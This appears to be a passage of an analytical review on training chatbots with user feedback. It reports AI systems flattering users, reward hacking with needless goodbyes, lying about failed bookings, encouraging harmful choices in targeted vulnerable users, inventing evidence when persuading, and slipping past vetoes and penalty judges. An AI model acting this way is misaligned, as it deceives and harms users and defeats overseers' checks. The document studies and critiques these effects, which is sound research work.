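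Warmth seems to be another trait that makes models agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked original and warmer versions of models the same questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, to separate errors caused by the suggestion from errors the models would have made anyway. A developer who selects for warmth because users enjoy it may therefore also get more agreement with false beliefs.

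Engagement hooks, such as a teaser at the end of an answer, are harder to explain this way. A rater who compares two single answers may find a teaser mildly annoying and mark the answer down. If training instead rewards longer conversations or return visits, the same teaser may raise the score. The theorem then predicts fewer teasers in the first case and more in the second. Findings about sycophancy in paired comparisons therefore don't show that the same training produces hooks.

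The mathematics can also separate a platform's contribution from people's existing preference for agreement. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in a private comparison and 57% of the time when the site displays other people's votes. The display has added about 0.08 to a reward gap of 0.20. At $\beta=10$, a model that starts at 30% agreement would reach 76% with the private ratings and 88% with the public ones. The platform would account for the last 12 points of the rise, and people's existing preference for the rest.

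## Chatbot users' reactions used as a reward

Users of a chatbot app react to its replies by tapping a heart or a thumb, asking for a different reply, continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect. A company that uses them as a reward trains its model directly on its own platform's incentive, with no forum, rater or voting site in between.

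### Companion chatbots tuned for longer conversations

The companion app Chai made an early attempt to use its users' reactions as a reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels. They trained small reward models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether a user would send another message. The app then used best-of-$N$ selection, in which GPT-J generated several drafts of a reply, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward. In live tests, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%.

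A 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model at all. The figures are relative changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most also improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought more people back than prolonging the chat did, so the choice of engagement measure can change which replies are selected.

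GPT-J's parameters stayed the same, so the language model itself learned nothing. But the system's usual replies shifted towards whatever had kept earlier users engaged. Irvine and colleagues measured what users did, not how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so their results can't show whether the chatbot became more flattering, more dramatic or simply more coherent.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

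In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained the language model itself, using the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. Users hearted only about 0.1% of messages, but the researchers chose hearts because they were still numerous enough in total, were clearly positive and correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that a user hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

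This link gives little reason to expect that more hearts will bring people back. Users who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return. A difference of 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the average heart rate. Even if hearts made people stay, the largest gain in the experiment, 0.028 percentage points, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

To build the reward model, Han and colleagues took a million conversations and increased the share that ended in a heart to 10%. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. In 85% of pairs, it scored the reply that had received a heart above the one that hadn't. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot models closely tracked how much each had changed how often users gave hearts in live tests (a correlation of 0.95). But it was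 poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart.

A heart also differs from ordinary preference data because the user hasn't compared two answers. She may heart a mediocre reply because she is in a good mood or because the conversation had been going well. To see how much the missing comparison mattered, the researchers took pairs from Anthropic's preference data, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on full pairs. This suggests that the training method works with single answers, but the experiment didn't test the effect of users' moods, because the labels still came from people who had compared both answers.

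The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Needless refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
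|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the high one (19% to 37%). Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are wider. With a better calculation, the larger increase would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the smaller one might not be.

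The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model. Only the differences between these scores matter, so the percentage losses that Han and colleagues report, 4% and 16%, mean little. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the high-weight model's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate-weight model, the figure is about 52%. Safety violations, measured on prompts written to provoke them, rose by about 1.4 points with the moderate weight and no further with the high one.

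The most visible change was in tone. Replies became bubblier, used more exclamation marks and were rated more positive by a sentiment classifier, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may be lonely or upset. Other researchers have found that models trained to be warm agree with false beliefs more often, but this study didn't test for that.

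The experiment changed only the weight on hearts, which makes it one of the few that come close to a counterfactual test for absorption. Using the platform's heart reactions as a reward moved the model's default tone toward the kind that gets more hearts, and a larger weight moved it further. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the app's design from that of users' general liking for warmth. To do that, Meta would also have to vary the feedback buttons, for example by replacing the heart with a button marked "accurate".

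### Fewer questions and more goodbyes

The two models trained on heart reactions tended to end conversations, although hearts were supposed to indicate lasting satisfaction. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the original model. One answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. The high-weight model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

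People often close a conversation with a heart, as they do with friends, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. This is reward hacking, since the chatbot raised its score without improving the conversation.

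Still, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those extra replies got twice the usual number of hearts, they would have added about 2% to the total. Farewells without the word would add a little more, but needless farewells probably get fewer hearts than well-timed ones. The most likely main cause of the gain is the cheerful tone.

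An unrequested follow-up question is a mild engagement hook because it invites the user to reply. Training on hearts halved the number of these questions, so the model had learned what earned hearts rather than how to hold attention in general. Chai's continuation reward would have had the opposite effect, since users are more likely to send another message after a question than after a goodbye. Whether training on users' reactions makes a model prolong conversations or end them therefore depends on which reaction the developer chooses.

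Han and colleagues reported hearts but not conversation length or return visits, so it isn't known whether the tuned models reduced Meta's usage. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, which should let the model say goodbye to someone who is leaving but discourage it from saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived.

### Meta's characters on Instagram and WhatsApp

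Meta has also built chatbots with engagement as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters. The last eight were released publicly on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. In week-long tests with randomly assigned users, the researchers measured breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who did). Seven of the eight releases raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of these gains came partly from new features, such as images the chatbot generates unprompted.

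The main reward in this training came from paid annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues found reactions from live users too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after heavy filtering. They tried hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only thumbs-up and whether the user continued, and used these to choose examples for fine-tuning. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

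Meta's twelfth version was optimized too hard for an imperfect reward. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The twelfth version also used far more emojis, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because the previous version had used many too and had raised depth by 18.2%. Meta's team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

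Over the whole series, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. The team also tracked needless refusals, stock phrases, emojis and broken formatting. Its main measures did not include flattery or emotional dependence, the obvious things to check in a companion product built to raise engagement. The releases therefore show that a developer can train a chatbot to be more engaging, but they reveal little about which of the chatbot's habits raised engagement.

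### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. This case is far less well controlled than Meta's experiments, and the public information about it comes from OpenAI's statements and journalists' interviews with its staff.

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into an update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

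Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose this version in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers made many candidates, picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. One candidate, known internally as HH, did best. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

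Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed wrong. A member of the team told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the team's judgement against good test scores and satisfied users. OpenAI says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

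OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise, including ChatGPT's reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports. In one, a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

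Users in the trial liked HH, but many who spoke up after the release hated it. A short trial may miss irritation that builds over days, and it averages the reactions of people who enjoy praise with those of people who can't stand it. The most vocal users may also differ from the rest, so the backlash doesn't prove that most people disliked the update.

### How much the thumbs reward contributed

OpenAI names several causes that acted together, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams found only one, the excessive weight that training had given to exchanges users liked. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because giving one reward more weight reduces the relative influence of the others.

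Changes to a reward that look harmless separately can do damage together. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the primary reward scores corrections 0.10 higher than agreement. At the strong optimisation pressure of 10 used in earlier examples, training cuts agreement to 14%. Now suppose three changes each move the reward by 0.05 in favour of agreement. A team that tested each change separately would find an agreement rate of 21%, which would not look alarming because it is still below the starting rate. Any two changes together give a rate of 30%, and all three give 41%.

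The timing also suggests that the new thumbs reward wasn't the only cause. OpenAI went back to a late March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the April update introduced the thumbs reward, that reward can't explain GG's sycophancy. But thumbs data may have influenced earlier versions in some other way, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says OpenAI normally uses them in teaching its models.

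*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, traces GPT-4o's sycophancy directly to training on the thumbs buttons, which is too simple given the other changes and GG's behaviour. Two OpenAI staff members quoted by Georgetown Law also gave different explanations. One said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the other said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

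OpenAI could settle the question by repeating the April training without the thumbs reward, and again without each of the other changes, then measuring sycophancy in every version. It has published no such comparison. The case is good evidence that training partly on users' reactions can coincide with a sharp rise in sycophancy, and that OpenAI considers the reactions a likely contributor, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

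### Choosing a version by its return rate

OpenAI included users' thumbs ratings in the reward that trained the model but, as far as published accounts show, used daily return visits only to help decide which finished candidate to release. These uses need separate remedies. OpenAI could have removed the ratings from the reward and still released the candidate that most encouraged users to return. Ignoring return visits, meanwhile, might still have left every candidate trained to please users.

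Choosing once among a few candidates is fairly weak optimisation. As with variants tested on Arena, the most flattering of five candidates will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the candidates are very similar, the choice can hardly change how flattering the product is. HH was already sycophantic when users first tried it, so training must have produced the behaviour, and the release decision let it reach users. But the effect can build up if each new version starts from the last winner. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and Meta's characters went through 15 versions.

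*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In each round, clinicians review up to three new candidate prompts, and the company discards any that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. It chooses among the rest mainly by how many users return the next day, treating user ratings and other measures of engagement as secondary. This process changes the instructions that shape the chatbot's behaviour, but not the language model's parameters.

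Slingshot's arrangement includes the sycophancy check that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Its weakness is that it assumes returning is good for people. *SAGE* defends this assumption by citing a study in which people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and by arguing that a chatbot can't help people who don't come back. However, people who feel better may also be more willing to continue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But those people may have been worse off to begin with. Neither correlation shows what the chatbot did to people, so neither can justify using return visits as a measure of benefit or harm.

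The commercial reasons for watching return rates remain. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

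### Developers' practice in late 2026

No leading developer appears to have said publicly how much weight users' reactions have in the rewards for its current models. The paper by Nie and colleagues is the most detailed disclosure, but it covers models that Meta released up to April 2025. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. A survey that asks people a month later whether some advice was good would reward different answers from a count of return visits. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

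Developers have said more about their tests. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy to its release checks, and that October it introduced a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

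The same document describes a safer way to use reactions. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error and tests whether the new model repeats it. Astra repeated these errors significantly less often than its predecessor. This use is safer because each complaint points to a claim that someone can check, and being pleasant doesn't help the model pass the test.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both is sensible, because a model that disparaged everything could get a perfect score on a test that only measured flattery.

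Published sycophancy scores are hard to compare. In OpenAI's own tests, sycophancy fell from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results. A companion page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists reductions of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early live tests of GPT-5.

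A different benchmark reverses the order. In Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, from April 2026, the newer GPT-5.2 was sycophantic 53% of the time and GPT-4o 34%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 53%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 68%. With a sample of 100, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is too large to be chance. The two benchmarks may measure different kinds of sycophancy, and they may have used different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated repeatedly. All these models are older than the ones developers were selling at the end of 2026.

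Even a reliable sycophancy score for a current model wouldn't show whether its developer rewards hearts, thumbs-up ratings or return visits, because other training can offset a reward that encourages sycophancy. OpenAI's primary reward signal apparently did this before April 2025.

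## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

Training a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it learns to exploit them would be unethical, so some researchers have used a second language model to play the users. The researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can look for harm afterwards. But the simulated users' preferences come from a language model and its instructions, so these experiments are better at showing how a reward can change a model than how often real people would give that reward.

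### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a chat model that already had safety training, to win approval in four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | Situation | What the trained chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encouraged it and stopped mentioning the consequences |
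| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claimed that the booking had worked, or talked the user out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Left out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political leaning | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Another copy of Llama 3 8B (GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting) estimated how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only good and bad examples, not two answers to the same request. They collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.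 Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

The rating model's instructions led it to reward harmful replies, though nobody told the chatbot to do harm. In the overspending conversations, the rating model was told that a vulnerable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking setting, it was told that the user doesn't like errors, and the chatbot was told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The experiment therefore assumes that some people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues found that, when people do, a simple training method quickly overrides safety training. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails, and say they wanted to show that the harm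 can emerge, not how often it does.

They also mention, as circumstantial evidence, that two of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, one of them Chai. Two cases can't show that the feedback was responsible.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people seeking therapy probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues tested groups of simulated users in which most rated such encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

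A short calculation shows why so few can be enough. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything the chatbot can see. If a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by $G$ and lowers anyone else's by $L$, it raises the expected rating when

$$qG>(1-q)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose $G$ and $L$ are equal, so the threshold is 50%. Without any clues, $q$ is 2% and the harmful reply doesn't pay. Now suppose the chatbot's notes mention a trait that 90% of vulnerable users have and only 1% of other users have. For a user with that trait,

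$$q=\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.01}\approx0.65$$

and the harmful reply pays. The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection if the chatbot can recognise them.

In the main experiment, the notes made this easy by describing vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster from an arbitrary clue, in a test where half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in hinting that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out the user's type by talking, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

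Average scores can hide this kind of behaviour. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original on these tests.

### Attempted remedies

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when it made up 75% of the mix, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data worked.

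They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings, which users would soon have discovered, and instead used subtler deception to steer them away from booking at all. In one example, a user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned a worry about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

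Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a dependable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in writing before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Later tests of the same idea

For obvious reasons, researchers have not reproduced the extreme behaviour with real users, but they have reproduced milder versions. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Meta and OpenAI's experience with hearts and thumbs-up ratings provides similar evidence.

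*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test with people. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the tuned and untuned models without knowing which was which. On scales from 1 to 10, the tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user. The participants again gave better ratings to answers with these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But they cared more about specific, concrete advice. Ratings rose by 4.9 points out of 100 for each extra point of specificity, and by 2.3 for each extra point of sycophancy.

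Real ratings therefore pushed the model in the direction Williams and colleagues feared, though only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of ratings, while Williams and colleagues kept collecting new feedback on each updated model. Repeated rounds of feedback from real people could push a model further.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for persuasion instead of approval. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They had three turns to convince a simulated juror, and the reward was the change in the juror's stated belief in guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. After 100 training steps against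 a sceptical juror, these rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial then contained at least one, compared with 73% after the smaller model had trained against an undecided juror, so a harder audience apparently led to more dishonesty.

Some of this was error rather than deceit. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims, even outside the role-play. But their use of misleading and coercive tactics barely fell when they were taught to recognise such claims almost perfectly.

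Subtracting a penalty for each such tactic from the reward worked better, reducing the number of tactics by 55–72%, although the models ended up much less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. This result is more encouraging than that of the vetoes in the earlier experiment. However, the same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the tactics, so the trained models may partly have learned to use tactics that it fails to detect.

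### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, specified less about what the audience would like. The title refers to an essay about destructive competition, and the bargain is giving up honesty and safety for success. They had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasive or popular text that stayed faithful to the source.

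For each of 1,024 training items per task, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. These simulated people saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against a source. El and Zou compared rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on the version that most of the audience chose, with text feedback, which also trains it to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed with its original on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harm.

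In the table, the first figure in each pair is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no gain.

| Task and harm | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
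| | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% |
| | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% |
| | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

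The most quoted result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is too large to be chance. On the same task, however, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter with text feedback and its posts still became more popular, so winning likes evidently didn't require more disinformation.

The labels are also broader than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means any number or statistic that isn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This check would miss false claims that contain no numbers, and it could flag harmless calculations. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back", which some candidates use anyway.

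### The mismatched figures in the abstract

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

The election figures in the abstract come from two different models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, which produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The harms in the abstract, 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures come from a single run.

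Correcting the abstract's pairs of figures doesn't overturn the finding, since success and harm both rose in all of these runs. Llama's election disinformation even rose by more than the abstract suggests. But the abstract can't be used to work out how much harm accompanies a given gain in success. It also reports the two in different units, with gains as percentage points above an even split and harms as relative increases from a low base. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024.

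The counts are so small that most of the individual increases could be due to chance. In a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent samples, only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would explain. The standard deviations that El and Zou report come from repeating GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Still, harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which suggests a real tendency, even if the comparisons aren't independent.

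The evidence that success requires harm is weaker. Misrepresentation rose most, by 57.1%, in a Qwen run that won almost no extra sales. Even in Qwen's best social media run, most of the gain must have come from something other than invented numbers, perhaps livelier writing. If the extra 3.1% of posts with invented numbers had won every vote instead of half, they would have added only 1.6 points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5.

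El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of a short biography. The trained models again became more successful, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons and fell in the other seven. Populism and misrepresentation increased in every run. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The amount of harm the training produces therefore depends on the simulated audience.

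This may also explain why the two experiments gave such different results. Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to prefer harmful replies and found extreme harm, while El and Zou gave their audience no such preference and found small, uneven increases in harm. Neither experiment used data from a real platform or varied a platform's rule, so neither can separate a platform's incentive from its users' preferences. El and Zou's set-up could be adapted to do so by having the same 20 characters choose the post they would like and then, separately, the post they would trust, and training one model on each set of choices.

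### Do simulated audiences share people's tastes?

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. They showed them 49 pairs of sales pitches, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make a person more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. The usual significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs. If choices about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used earlier for groups of raters implies that they carry as much information as about 330 independent choices, and the gain would probably still be real.

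So GPT-4o-mini and real shoppers seem to choose similar sales pitches. But this doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive. El and Zou didn't run this check for campaign statements or social media posts, where people's preferences may differ more from the simulated audience's. The simulated audience was also odd. The two sample biographies they print belong to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

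Kirk and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated participants put the four models in the same overall order as the real participants did, but they picked their real counterpart's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulated audience can therefore match the average preference while predicting individual preferences little better than chance, which is a problem for research on vulnerable minorities.

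Simulated and real participants had similar preferences for longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, so a reward for flattery in a simulation is not just an artefact of using a language model. Other preferences were artefacts, such as a bias towards the model read first. Simulated participants ranked the first model they read as best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while real people slightly favoured the last. This bias would add a lot of noise to a contest between two messages unless the researchers shuffled the order.

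*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that the simulators were excessively cooperative and gave more positive feedback. But simulated users don't always make an AI look better than it is. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

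The most telling evidence on persuasion comes from real sales. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulated messages closely matched those of eventual buyers. Among people who didn't buy, however, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers asked about the price when the real ones said they were busy. Prompting the model to allow for customers losing interest didn't solve the problem, because it then simulated a loss of interest in the wrong customers.

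A model trained on such customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. El and Zou's simulated shoppers had even less freedom, since their instructions said they would buy one of the two products. A pushy or dubious pitch could lose to a rival but couldn't drive the customer away. El and Zou also suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims, because they have outside knowledge. For both reasons, the simulation probably overstates the reward for dishonesty, at least where people can check a claim or leave.

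It is also hard to tell why a simulated audience preferred a message, because changing one detail in a prompt may change what a language model infers about things the prompt doesn't mention. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), Gui and Toubia found signs of this in simulated economic experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used as their audience. For example, if a post with a higher death toll gets more likes from simulated readers, the cause may be the number itself or a change in what the model infers about the account that posted it.

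### Do the harms spread beyond the trained task?

El and Zou tested their models only on new items from the same tasks, with instructions to seek sales, votes or likes. Their results therefore don't show whether the models' default behavior, without such instructions, has changed.

Williams and colleagues found that their models also behaved harmfully on related topics they hadn't been trained on, and sometimes in a different setting. The model trained to give risky advice, for instance, consistently lied about bookings. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice. But these new tasks resembled the training tasks, since each gave the model a user to please or persuade.

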